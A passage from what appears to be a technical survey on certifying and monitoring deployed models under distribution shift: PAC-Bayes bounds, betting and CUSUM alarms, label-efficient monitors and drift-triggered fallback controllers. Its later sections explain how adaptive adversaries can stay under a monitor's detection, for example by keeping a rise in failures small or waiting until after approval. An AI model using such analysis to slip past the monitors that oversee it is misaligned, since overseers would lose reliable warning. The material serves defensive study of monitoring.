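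For a fixed filter under a drift cap, the shape of the weights matters less than their effective sample size. A window of $w$ steps has an effective sample size of $w$ and an average age of about $w/2$ steps. Exponential smoothing, which multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta}$ for each step into the past, has an effective sample size of about $2/\eta$ and an average age of about $1/\eta$, again half the effective sample size. With $\eta=0.0008$, it gives nearly the same bias, Hoeffding error and excess (3.7 points) as the window of 2,470 messages.

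### When only the inputs change

A provider may know that the mix of messages has changed while the filter's failure rate on each type of message has stayed the same. This is called covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the correct answer given the input does not. The change can be arbitrarily sudden.

Suppose the log holds 9,000 English messages with 4 failures and 1,000 messages in other languages with 6 failures. The filter then goes into service in a region where half the mail is English. Let $Q$ be the old distribution of messages and $P$ the new one. The density ratio $r^*$ is the probability of a message under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. It equals $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for English messages and $0.5/0.1=5$ for the others. Weighting each loss by its ratio corrects the mix exactly, since

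$$R_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[r^*(Z)\,\ell(\theta,Z)\right].$$

The weighted failure rate on the log is 0.32%, about three times the raw rate of 0.1% and above the old certificate of 0.21%. To certify the new mix, the provider can divide the weighted losses by 5, so that they lie in $[0,1]$, apply the reference bound and multiply the result by 5. This gives a bound of 0.75%, which is valid if the log came from one fixed distribution and the provider knew the ratio in advance.

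Part of the increase comes from uneven weights. The effective sample size of weights $r_1,\dots,r_t$ is $(\sum_i r_i)^2/\sum_i r_i^2$, which in the example is 3,600 of the 10,000 messages. If the log had held only 10 non-English messages, each would have a weight of 500, and the effective sample size would be about 40. If it had held none because such mail had never arrived before, the ratio would not exist, and no weighting of the log could provide information about the risk on half of the new mail.

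In practice the ratio is unknown and the provider has to learn it. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network $r_\theta$ for the purpose and split the error of the weighted estimate $\hat R_t$ accordingly:

$$R_P-\hat R_t=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[(r^*-r_\theta)\,\ell\right]}_{\text{ratio bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[r_\theta\,\ell\right]-\hat R_t}_{\text{generalisation gap}} .$$

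PAC-Bayes theory bounds the generalisation gap, which shrinks as the log grows, but the ratio bias shrinks only if the learned ratio improves. For losses in $[0,1]$, this bias is at most the average absolute error of the ratio under $Q$, and also at most the root-mean-square error of the ratio multiplied by the root-mean-square loss.

Suppose the provider believes that 40% of the new mail is non-English when the true share is 50%. The learned ratios are then 0.67 and 4, and the weighted failure rate on the log is 0.27% instead of 0.32%. The limit on this bias based on the average absolute error is 20 percentage points, which makes any certificate for a rare failure worthless. If the filter's failure rate on old mail is 0.1%, the root-mean-square limit is about one point, because it shrinks when the loss is rarely nonzero. Both limits are much larger than the actual bias, and the provider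 can't compute either from data because they depend on the true ratio.

Enabe and Provasi reduce the bias by making the learned ratio satisfy identities that hold for the true ratio. Its average under $Q$ must be 1, and for selected features the weighted average over old data must match the average over new data. In the example, matching the share of non-English messages would correct the mistaken 40%. A penalty on large weights protects the effective sample size. They fit the network with a least-squares criterion that ranks candidate ratios by their distance from the true ratio, but the criterion differs from that distance by an unknown constant, so a low value doesn't measure the remaining error.

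Enabe and Provasi's certificate holds for all sample sizes above a minimum at once, using the same geometric epochs technique as Chugg and colleagues. The growing sample consists of independent draws from one old distribution, and the target is one fixed new distribution, so the certificate does not cover a target that keeps changing. In a pre-registered study, they tested the method on simulated data with a known ratio and on public tabular datasets with natural shifts. The weighted training reduced errors on the new data. In one case the fixed-sample bound held less often than guaranteed, and the shortfall followed the size of the label shift, meaning the change in how common each answer was. They take this to confirm that the covariate shift assumption is needed. If a provider had only unlabelled new messages, the certificate would have failed with no sign in the inputs that the assumption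 was false.

### Which shifts reweighting repairs

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a broken guarantee different repairs can restore. They certify a gate that lets a model act only when a confidence score is high enough. The certificate covers precision, the share of correct outputs among the requests the gate lets through, with a target of 90%. It assumes the requests in service come from the same distribution as the labelled sample used to compute it.

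The experiment used CLINC150, a dataset of user requests that a classifier must assign to an intent, mixed with out-of-scope requests that fit none. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the original pool. The researchers trained five models, drew 30 repetitions for each and applied two kinds of shift. The label-prior shift raised the share of out-of-scope requests. The conditional-outcome shift left the requests unchanged but turned a fraction of the confident correct outputs into errors, as if the right answer to some familiar requests had changed.

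When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the old gate's precision fell to 75.3%. The table shows the results of each repair. Coverage is the share of requests the gate still served.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the exact ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional, 5% severity | New labels from the shifted data | 91.3% | 51.7% |
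| Conditional, 10% severity | New labels from the shifted data | no certificate | 0% |

Exact reweighting restored the 90% target but left more than half the traffic unserved. With estimated ratios, the gate served more requests but missed the target because the ratio estimates were biased. Reweighting could not correct for the conditional shift. The input distribution did not change, so every density ratio was 1 and the weighted estimate was the same as the unweighted one.

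New labels can correct for a conditional shift only if the model remains accurate enough to certify. Priye and colleagues calculate how many labelled outputs a gate needs for an 80% chance of passing a 10% error limit, when the certificate is allowed a 5% chance of being wrong. One group with a true error of 5% needs 179. Fifty groups that each need their own certificate require 450 apiece, or 13,407 apiece if the true error is 9%. A shift that pushes the error toward the limit can therefore end certification long before the error exceeds the limit. This may be why the gate closed at 10% severity, since turning a tenth of the confident correct outputs into errors would use up the entire error allowance. Detection was also slow. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

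### Disagreement between models

PAC-Bayes theory offers another way to use unlabelled messages, because a posterior contains many models whose predictions may disagree. Pascal Germain and co-authors developed this approach, called PAC-Bayesian domain adaptation, in 2013 and 2020. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) restate and prove the theorem of Germain and co-authors in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*.

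Draw two filters independently from $\rho$ and show them the same message. Let $A$ and $A'$ be 1 if the respective filter misjudges it and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be 1 if their verdicts differ. With only two possible verdicts, spam or not spam, the filters differ exactly when one of them is wrong. Therefore

$$A+A'=D+2AA' .$$

Both filters come from the same posterior and have the same expected failure rate. Taking expectations and halving gives, for any distribution of messages,

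$$R(\rho)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[D]+\mathbb{E}[AA'] .$$

The risk is half the rate of disagreement plus the rate at which both filters fail together. Apply this to the old distribution $S$ and the new distribution $T$, subtract, and replace each difference by its absolute value:

$$R_T(\rho)\le R_S(\rho)+\tfrac12\left|\mathbb{E}_T[D]-\mathbb{E}_S[D]\right|+\lambda_\rho,\qquad \lambda_\rho=\left|\mathbb{E}_T[AA']-\mathbb{E}_S[AA']\right| .$$

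A PAC-Bayes certificate on old data bounds $R_S(\rho)$. The provider can estimate the disagreement term from messages alone, by comparing verdicts. Estimating $\lambda_\rho$ requires labels from the new distribution, which the provider lacks.

How much of a rise in risk appears as disagreement depends on how many of the posterior's filters make the same mistake. If a share $p$ of the posterior misjudges a message, that message adds $p$ to the risk, with $p(1-p)$ going into the disagreement part and $p^2$ into the joint part. When a new kind of spam fools a tenth of the filters, nine tenths of the added risk appears as disagreement. When it fools half of them, the added risk splits evenly between the two parts. Spam that fools all of them produces no disagreement, so the whole rise in risk is in $\lambda_\rho$. If the provider runs one fixed filter, no shift can produce disagreement, so $\lambda_\rho$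 always equals $|R_T-R_S|$ and the bound holds but is uninformative.

A provider who wants a numerical bound must assume a limit on $\lambda_\rho$, which in effect means assuming that the models share no new blind spot. Filters trained on the same corrections are likely to share blind spots, and a spammer who tests messages against the filter is looking for one.

### A forecaster trained on its certificate

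Huang and colleagues instead use the theorem to adjust a time-series forecaster in service, with data such as electricity readings, influenza reports and weather. The original model stays frozen, and a small added component corrects its output. A posterior over that component's parameters supplies the disagreement. Once the true outcome of each forecast is known, the method updates the component by minimising the latest forecast error plus an online certificate. The certificate has three terms: the loss on stored old data, a martingale-based allowance for sampling error and model choice, and half the change in disagreement on recent inputs.

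Training on a PAC-Bayes bound is legitimate in itself, because the bound holds for all posteriors at once. It also helped in an ablation study by Huang and colleagues, where removing the certificate from the objective raised the mean absolute error in all 21 comparisons.

The resulting number is no longer a guarantee, however, because the online certificate omits $\lambda_\rho$. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the certificate as a monitoring signal and a regulariser. The omission matters more in training than in passive reporting, because an optimiser given the disagreement term but not $\lambda_\rho$ can lower its objective by making the sampled models agree, which moves risk from the measured terms into $\lambda_\rho$. The KL term discourages a complete collapse of the posterior, but it does not measure $\lambda_\rho$.

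The formula differs from the theorem in several smaller ways. The method estimates disagreement from five sampled models and a window of recent inputs, without allowing for the error in that estimate. It also estimates the variance terms from old residuals. The theory covers a capped loss, $\min\{1,\text{error}^2/\tau^2\}$ for a threshold $\tau$, not the mean absolute or squared error that the experiments report. A valid bound on the capped loss would still be useful, since it would limit the probability of a forecast error of $\tau$ or more.

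Huang and colleagues also computed the full bound after the event, with the true outcomes and the missing term included:

| Data and forecast length | Actual capped loss | Full bound |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 steps | 0.986 | 1.085 |
| Influenza, 48 steps | 0.946 | 1.037 |
| Weather, nearby city, 96 steps | 0.723 | 0.796 |
| Weather, distant city, 96 steps | 0.844 | 0.926 |

Two of the four bounds are at least 1, and the loss can't exceed 1, so they are uninformative. The other two are close to the actual loss, but they need labels that weren't available when the forecasts were made. Once a provider has those labels, it can apply the reference bound to them directly, without an old distribution or a disagreement term.

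The online certificate has some value as a warning signal. Its correlation with the mean absolute error ranged from 0.24 on the weather data to 0.59 on the electricity data. But in a sensitivity test on electricity data, it responded little to a large rise in error. The uncorrected forecaster's error had risen almost fivefold after the move to a different transformer. At the default scale, the disagreement term, which should respond to new inputs, contributed at most about 0.03 to a certificate of 1.44.

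## Alarms for rising risk in a deployed model

A provider who can't justify an assumption about drift has no bound on present risk, but can still look for evidence that the risk has risen. A certificate shows how high the risk may be, given the log, whereas an alarm needs evidence that the risk exceeds a limit. After 100 messages without a failure, the reference bound is 4.7%, so the provider can't certify a limit of 1%. But the log contains no evidence that the risk is above 1%, so there is no reason for an alarm.

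### Betting against the limit

Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest failure rate the provider tolerates, and $\alpha$ the acceptable probability of a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the limit with a gambler who bets on failure. The gambler starts with a wealth of $W_0=1$. Before each message, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_i$ between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$ on the basis of the history, and the outcome then changes the wealth by a factor:

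$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1+\lambda_i(\ell_i-\varepsilon)\right).$$

The wealth rises after each failure and falls after each success, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$. If the conditional risk $\mu_i$ is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, the expected factor $1+\lambda_i(\mu_i-\varepsilon)$ is at most 1, so the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$.

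Unlike the wealth behind the reference bound, this one contains only known quantities, so the provider can update it after every message.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1% and the gambler expects a rate of 5% if something goes wrong. The stake that makes the wealth grow fastest when the rate is 5% is $0.04/(0.01\times0.99)\approx4.04$. Each failure then multiplies the wealth by 5 and each success by about 0.96. With $\alpha=0.05$, the alarm comes at 20 coins, which the gambler reaches if the third failure occurs by message 47, the fourth by message 87, the fifth by message 127, and so on. If the failure rate is 5% from the start, the alarm comes after about 89 messages on average.

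A provider can use betting alarms without missing a better kind of alarm. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, study monitors that check whether an autonomous agent's surroundings still fit the model behind its safety proof. For a broad class of such models, they prove that any monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ has a betting counterpart that keeps this guarantee and never raises its alarm later. The model in which the next message is a failure with probability between 0 and $\varepsilon$ belongs to this class, so the provider only has to choose good stakes.

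### What an alarm and a silence mean

The false-alarm guarantee applies only when the conditional risk never exceeds the limit. In that case, the chance of any alarm is at most $\alpha$, however long the monitor runs. An alarm is therefore evidence that the risk exceeded the limit at some past step, though the risk may have fallen again since.

The probability that a given alarm is false can be much higher than $\alpha$. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 filters, each with $\alpha=0.05$, and only 10 of them ever exceed the risk limit. The company may see about 50 false alarms and at most 10 justified ones.

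A similar problem arises when one model has many settings. Timans and colleagues run a separate wealth process for each candidate decision threshold and keep the thresholds that have not triggered an alarm. They note that the guarantee holds over time for each threshold, but not for all thresholds jointly. A provider who wants a joint guarantee for 20 thresholds can raise the alarm level from 20 coins to 400.

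The absence of an alarm does not by itself certify that the risk is low. A monitor that always bets zero satisfies the false-alarm guarantee because it never raises an alarm. A real monitor may raise no alarm because the risk is low, but also because too few failures have accumulated, the bets are tuned to a different failure rate, or labels have stopped arriving. To show that the risk is below the limit, the provider has to bet on success, which again requires a certificate.

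### Running average or current risk

This line of work starts from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022). Its monitor compares an upper bound on the model's risk before deployment, computed from a labelled sample, with a time-uniform lower bound on the running average risk in service. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance, so changes in the data that do little harm do not trigger it.

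In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. An alarm therefore required evidence that the running average error was about 7.5 points above the old error rate. They also tested networks trained on clean images on corrupted ones. For handwritten digits, the only corruption they tried that was consistently harmful was a geometric distortion called "translate", although it looks mild to people. The method needs the true label of each monitored case, but labels may arrive late or in batches. The deployment data must be independent, though their distribution may change.

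Timans and colleagues drop the independence assumption and test a stricter condition, that the conditional risk stays within the limit at every step. Whether a betting test addresses this condition or the running average depends on the stakes. With a constant stake $\lambda$, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1+\lambda(\mu_i-\varepsilon)\right)\le\left(1+\lambda(\bar R_t-\varepsilon)\right)^t .$$

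Dividing $W_t$ by the left side gives a martingale. While the running average $\bar R_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the right side is at most 1, so $W_t$ cannot exceed this martingale. An alarm at a constant stake is therefore evidence that the running average has exceeded $\varepsilon$, a stronger finding than a violation at one step.

That finding takes a long time to reach after a good record. In the earlier drift example, a gambler with the constant stake of 4.04 loses money during the 10,000 good steps and ends with about $10^{-172}$ coins. After the jump to 5%, the gambler needs about 9,700 more steps to reach 20 coins. The best constant stake for this example is about 0.22, and it still needs about 3,000 bad steps to reach 20 coins.

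Timans and colleagues instead adjust the stake to the observed error rate and its variance. The stake is zero while the observed rate is below the limit, so the gambler loses nothing. But if the estimate uses the whole log, the gambler starts betting only when the observed rate passes 1%, after about 2,250 bad steps. They therefore also compute the estimate from a sliding window of recent cases. The guarantee still holds as long as each stake depends only on the past and the wealth keeps all its factors. Discarding old factors starts a new test, with a new chance of a false alarm.

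In their outlier-detection experiment, a classifier trained on photographs had to flag pictures of house numbers, whose share rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The monitor received one label per step, with an error limit of 10% and $\alpha=0.1$. Comparing the running error rate directly with the limit produced many false alarms. Among the methods that kept their guarantee, the betting monitor had the shortest delays, both here and on satellite images whose content changed over the years. In their worst-case analysis, the delay grows with the time before the shift, the same weakness as in the drift example.

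### Starting again at every step

Change detection keeps a long record of low risk from delaying an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the classical construction, which goes back to Gary Lorden in 1971 and starts a new test at every step, raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The monitor's average time to a false alarm is the mean number of steps until an alarm when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the number of steps between a rise in risk and the alarm.

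If each test has a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$. This follows from a betting argument. If a new gambler enters a casino with one coin at every step, the gamblers have brought in $t$ coins after $t$ steps. No game favours them, so their expected total wealth is at most $t$. If the provider stops when the total reaches 100,000 coins, the expected total on stopping is at least 100,000, so the expected number of steps must be too. Waiting until a single gambler holds 100,000 coins takes at least as long. By the same reasoning, the chance of a false alarm in the first $T$ steps is at most $T/100{,}000$, or 1% for the first 1,000 steps.

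The provider only has to track the richest gambler, which it can do by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This procedure, known as CUSUM, dates from the 1950s. Its guarantee is weaker than that of a single test, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm even if the risk stays constant.

Now suppose that the provider knows both rates in the drift example, 0.1% before the jump and 5% after it. The best bet multiplies the wealth by $0.05/0.001=50$ at each failure and by $0.95/0.999\approx0.951$ at each success. After the jump, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

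$$\mathrm{kl}(0.05\,\|\,0.001)=0.05\ln50+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.999}\approx0.148$$

per step. With an alarm level of 100,000 coins, the delay is about $\ln(100{,}000)/0.148\approx78$ steps, or four failures. This is an asymptotic formula, accurate when false alarms are rare, but it agrees with a direct count. Four failures trigger the alarm if they fall within 86 consecutive messages, and at a risk of 5% they take 80 messages on average.

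Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 16 steps. But even under these ideal conditions, in about three runs out of four the monitor has not raised an alarm after 50 steps at the higher risk.

| Rule in the drift example | Guarantee against false alarms | Steps after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Running certificate exceeds 1% | None | 1,150 |
| Bets against a 1% limit, best constant stake | At most 5% chance of ever having one | 3,000 |
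| Restarted bets against a 1% limit | At least 100,000 steps on average | 280 |
| Restarted bets against the old rate of 0.1% | At least 100,000 steps on average | 78 |

The running certificate is slow because it averages every bad step with 10,000 good ones. Restarting matters as much as knowing the rates. If the gambler made the same bets against 0.1% without resetting the wealth, the good period would reduce one coin to about $e^{-463}$, and the alarm would come about 3,200 steps after the jump. The alarm in the third row takes 280 steps because it tolerates any risk up to 1%, and failures are weaker evidence against 1% than against 0.1%.

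### Unknown rates and late labels

The provider rarely knows the new rate in advance, and bets designed for a rate of 5% may miss a smaller rise. If the risk increases tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, a gambler who bets on 5% tends to lose wealth over time, so an alarm would need a chance cluster of failures.

The remedy is to split each starting coin among several bets, as the prior splits it among models. With ten bets on different rates, the total wealth is always at least a tenth of what the best bet would have earned with the whole coin. This adds $\ln10\approx2.3$ to the evidence needed. The table gives the asymptotic delays for an alarm level of 100,000 coins, assuming the true rate is one of the ten.

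| New rate | Known in advance | Bets on 5% | Ten bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 820 | no steady growth | 980 |
| 2% | 280 | 400 | 340 |
| 5% | 78 | 78 | 93 |
| 20% | 13 | 16 | 16 |

Detection therefore takes about a fifth longer when the provider doesn't know the rate. A small rise takes far longer to detect than a large one, even when the provider knows the rate. A spammer who understands the monitor could exploit this by keeping the rise small.

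Late or missing labels often add more delay. If users report mistakes 1,000 messages late, the delay rises from 78 steps to about 1,078, and the filter makes about 54 mistakes in that time. If the provider can check only one message in ten, picked at random, the delay is about 780 steps, with about 39 mistakes. If users report only half of all mistakes both before and after the jump, the reported error rate rises from 0.05% to 2.5%, and the delay doubles to about 156 steps.

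### Monitoring with few labels or none

One way to save labels is to let another model judge most of the cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine one true label per step with 15 unlabelled cases that a second model labels. Their estimate of the risk at each step is

$$\eta\times(\text{average machine-scored loss on the 15})+(\text{true loss}-\eta\times\text{machine-scored loss})\ \text{on the labelled case}.$$

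The number $\eta$ sets how much weight the machine's labels receive. The two machine-scored terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is. A good second model reduces the variance. But the estimate can range from $-\eta$ to $1+\eta$, and rescaling it to $[0,1]$ to fit the theorem removes some of the benefit.

Like Podkopaev and Ramdas, Zhang and colleagues test the running average risk, because they want to detect lasting degradation. In one experiment, they monitored a small language model that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The running average risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, while a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. Their monitor thus needed about 30 fewer true labels, but it also used some 7,500 machine-labelled cases. The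 alarm came between steps 450 and 509 depending on the labelling model, and was earlier with stronger models.

On images with gradually increasing noise, the running average passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 760 and the label-only monitor at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true labels, raised no alarm during the test. These experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25% by default, and a lower probability would have lengthened the delays.

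The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) needs labelled data from before deployment but none afterwards. It trains a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's errors. These predictions are often inaccurate, so the method uses them only to flag likely high-error cases, then tests whether the running share of high-error cases has risen.

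The false-alarm guarantee assumes that, on average over the steps so far, wrongly flagged cases are no more common in deployment than they were in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. The provider can't check the assumption without labels.

Across many artificial shifts on four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the shifts that a version with true labels would have reported, and 11% of its alarms were false. The design by Podkopaev and Ramdas, when given predicted errors directly, detected 67% of those shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the shift began at step 3,300, the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts and raised its alarm at step 3,727 on average.

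For the spam filter, missed rises in risk would probably be the larger problem. An error predictor trained on old mistakes may not recognise a new kind of spam that the filter also misses. The share of messages the predictor flags as likely errors would then stay constant while the risk rose, just as models that make the same mistakes show no disagreement.

### From an alarm to an action

An alarm reduces harm only if someone acts on it. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) builds the response into the monitor. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the average loss in a recent window. The model keeps running, with minor corrections if necessary, only while this bound is below the limit. Continued operation therefore requires evidence that the loss is acceptable, whereas an ordinary alarm requires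 evidence that it is too high. When the bound exceeds the limit, the controller sends cases to a fallback such as human review and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

The guarantee comes from random sampling, so the method needs no assumption about how the data drift. But the guarantee covers the window's average loss, and the current risk may be higher. In the experiments, labels also arrived 50 steps late, so the newest cases in the window were unchecked.

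Lamaakal and colleagues compared the controller with simpler policies on three streams, with a limit of 20% and $\delta=0.05$. Costs are in units where one retraining costs 12 and one label costs 0.05.

| Stream | Policy | Safety violations | Detection delay | Recovery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital images | Alarm only | 46 | 22 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Hospital images | Controller without certificate | 7 | 19 | 98 | 18.7 |
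| Hospital images | Controller with certificate | 0 | 20 | 62 | 24.6 |
| Drawings and photographs | Alarm only | 63 | 28 | 260 | 4.1 |
| Drawings and photographs | Controller without certificate | 11 | 23 | 141 | 22.5 |
| Drawings and photographs | Controller with certificate | 1 | 24 | 88 | 29.8 |
| Artificial drift | Alarm only | 52 | 16 | 185 | 2.6 |
| Artificial drift | Controller without certificate | 8 | 14 | 84 | 16.8 |
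| Artificial drift | Controller with certificate | 0 | 15 | 58 | 21.2 |

All three policies detected the drift at about the same time, so the improvement came from how they responded. The detection delays were shorter than the 50 steps that labels took to arrive, which suggests that the first warning came from unlabelled signals, such as changes in the model's confidence.

A limit of 20% is easy to certify, but this policy is harder to use for rare failures. Suppose the spam filter may run only while the reference bound for its last 1,000 messages is below 1%, at $s=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. All 1,000 messages need labels, and the filter must stop when the window contains four failures. If the window contains one old failure at the jump to 5%, the filter stops after about 60 steps. But at a constant risk of 0.1%, a window also reaches four failures by chance about once every 16,000 steps, and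 the provider then has to switch off a sound filter until one of them leaves the window.

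## Inputs chosen by an adversary

A spammer can test messages against the filter, read the provider's published certificates and choose each new message based on everything that has happened so far. The reference bound stays valid against such a spammer, but how informative it is for the provider depends on how the spammer behaves and whether the spammer can predict the filter's verdict.

### Why no strategy breaks the bound

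An attack strategy is a rule that turns each possible history into a probability distribution over next messages. Let $A_i$ be the distribution that the rule prescribes at step $i$, and let $z$ stand for a message with its correct label. The conditional risk of model $\theta$ is then

$$\mu_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim A_i}\left[\ell(\theta,z)\right].$$

The spammer's strategy enters the proof only through the conditional risk. Each factor of the gambler's wealth has an expected value of at most 1 for any conditional risk, whether that risk arose by chance or by the spammer's calculation. When the spammer finds a better message, the odds in the fictitious game change. At $s=1$, a correct classification multiplies the wealth by 1.0006 if the conditional risk is 0.1%, and by 1.46 if it is 50%. The guarantee holds even if the spammer knows the prior, $s$, $\delta$ and every past certificate.

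A spammer might also try to make the certificate false, for example to embarrass the provider. By Ville's inequality, no strategy succeeds with probability above 5%. If a filter has a constant risk of 0.1%, its certificate already fails with probability very close to 5% without an adversary. This is because the gambler's wealth is a martingale that eventually falls towards zero, so the chance that it reaches 20 coins first is almost exactly 1 in 20. The spammer can therefore barely raise the probability of failure.

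### What the valid figure means

Suppose a spammer has 100 versions of one message, and only one of them fools the filter. If the spammer picks a version at random each time, the conditional risk is 1%, and 10,000 such messages with 100 failures give a certificate of about 1.6%. This certificate is correct for random picking, but a spammer who learns which version works can send only that one, and every message will get through.

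Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) study this gap in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, for classifiers whose inputs an attacker may change slightly. Their PAC-Bayes bounds cover the average risk under changes drawn from a given distribution, which may depend on the input. They prove that this risk is at most the chance that at least one of several draws causes an error, which is at most the risk under the worst possible change. In the example, these risks are 1% for a single draw, 9.6% for ten draws and 100% for the worst case.

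They also prove that the worst-case risk exceeds the average risk by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of attacked inputs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Here the distance is 0.99, exactly the gap between the average risk of 1% and the worst-case risk of 100%. But to compute it, the provider would have to know the worst attack on every input, and Viallard and colleagues describe finding that attack as intractable for the weighted majority votes they study.

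A patient spammer may send ordinary mail first and attack later. The certificate remains true throughout, and before the first attack it gives no warning. Suppose the filter has a risk of 0.1% on ordinary mail and the provider acts when the certificate passes 1%. A spammer who then sends only messages that work can get the following number through before the certificate passes the limit:

| Ordinary messages before the attack | Certificate before the attack | Successful attacks with the certificate still below 1% |
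|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.21% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 0.16% | 534 |

The formula is public, so the spammer can work out these numbers too.

The bound is least informative when the filter is a fixed program and the spammer chooses messages by a fixed rule. The history then determines every outcome in advance, as in the earlier oracle-history case, so the running average risk equals the observed failure frequency and the certificate adds no information beyond a count of the failures.

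The provider can leave the spammer's rule out of the history and treat the choices as random. The certificate then bounds an average over the messages the spammer might have sent, weighted by a probability distribution that nobody knows.

### Drawing the model after the input

Randomising the filter brings back chance that the spammer does not control, provided that the moves come in the right order:

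1. The provider fixes the distribution $\rho_i$ from the history.
2. The spammer, who may know $\rho_i$ and all earlier draws, fixes the message.
3. The provider draws a model $\theta_i$ from $\rho_i$ with fresh randomness and applies it.

The probability of failure in step 3 is then the share of $\rho_i$ on predictors that the message fools. Online learning theory uses the same order. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023), the learner announces only a probability for its guess, and the adversary sets the correct answer without seeing the learner's internal randomness. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) includes an adversary who knows the current probabilities and all past draws. This adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the more probable expert and 0 to the other, so a learner who draws one of the two has an expected loss of at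 least one half in every round.

To see what happens when the order changes, take two filters, A and B. One text fools only A, another fools only B, and no text fools both. If the provider always uses the same filter, the spammer always succeeds. If the provider uses a fifty-fifty mixture of the two, any attack fails at least half the time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) uses a similar pair of classifiers to show this benefit of mixing. The next table compares 1,000 attacks on such a mixture, with $\pi=\rho$, so the KL term is zero.

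| | Spammer chooses before the draw | Spammer learns the draw first |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the filter in use | about 500 | 1,000 |
| Average failures of A and B on the same messages | 500 | 500 |
| Reference bound | 63% | 63% |

The theorem is correct in both columns. At every step, exactly one of the two filters fails, so the average risk over $\rho$ is 50%. But users in the second column face a failure rate of 100%, because the filter in use is always the one that misclassifies the message. The average risk over $\rho$ equals the risk of the randomised predictor only if the draw is independent of the message, given the history. With 100 filters that each have their own blind spot, the same leak would raise the failure rate from 1% to 100%.

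The incurred certificate, which counts only the failures of the version in service, reaches 100% in the second column. A provider who uses a randomised predictor should therefore compute both figures. A large gap between the two failure counts is evidence that the draws have leaked.

The provider also needs to draw a new filter for every message. If the provider draws one filter at the start and keeps it, the spammer can learn from a single test message which filter is in use. But with fresh draws, a spammer who sends the same text ten times gets ten chances. At a failure rate of 50% per message, the probability that at least one copy gets through is 99.9%.

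Mixing helps only if the models have different weaknesses, because a message that fools every model in the posterior succeeds whichever one is drawn. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) explains that mixing helps because an efficient attack on one classifier in a well-chosen pair does not work on the other.

A provider who can't keep the draws secret can use the posterior's weighted majority vote, which involves no draw. Viallard and colleagues use the standard result that the risk of this vote is at most twice the average risk of its voters, because the vote can be wrong only when voters with at least half of the posterior's weight are wrong. This is true of each message separately, so it holds under any attack. Doubling the reference bound therefore gives a valid certificate for the majority vote on the same messages. In the example of A and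 B, the doubled figure exceeds 100%, so it is useless, which is appropriate because the two filters tie on every attack.

### Attacks that begin after approval

The patient spammer is a problem for every test that ends before deployment. Singh's October 2026 preprint, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how many failures such an attacker can cause. It treats an AI system as a black box that either produces a harmful event in a trial or does not.

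Singh's certificate is a one-time approval instead of a running figure. The evaluator chooses a reference rate $p_0$, a higher rate $q$ that the test must exclude, and an error probability $\beta$. If the conditional event rate is at least $q$ throughout the test, the probability of approval is at most $\beta$. The preprint's standard test is again a bet on success. Each trial without an event multiplies the wealth by $(1-p_0)/(1-q)$, each event multiplies it by $p_0/q$, and the system is approved when the wealth reaches $1/\beta$.

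The attacker does nothing until the system is approved, sees when approval comes and keeps access afterwards. Nobody inspects the later outcomes or withdraws the approval. During the test, the evaluator's entire record has the same distribution as it would for an unattacked system. Any test therefore approves both systems with the same probability, even if it adapts to the data or uses private randomness.

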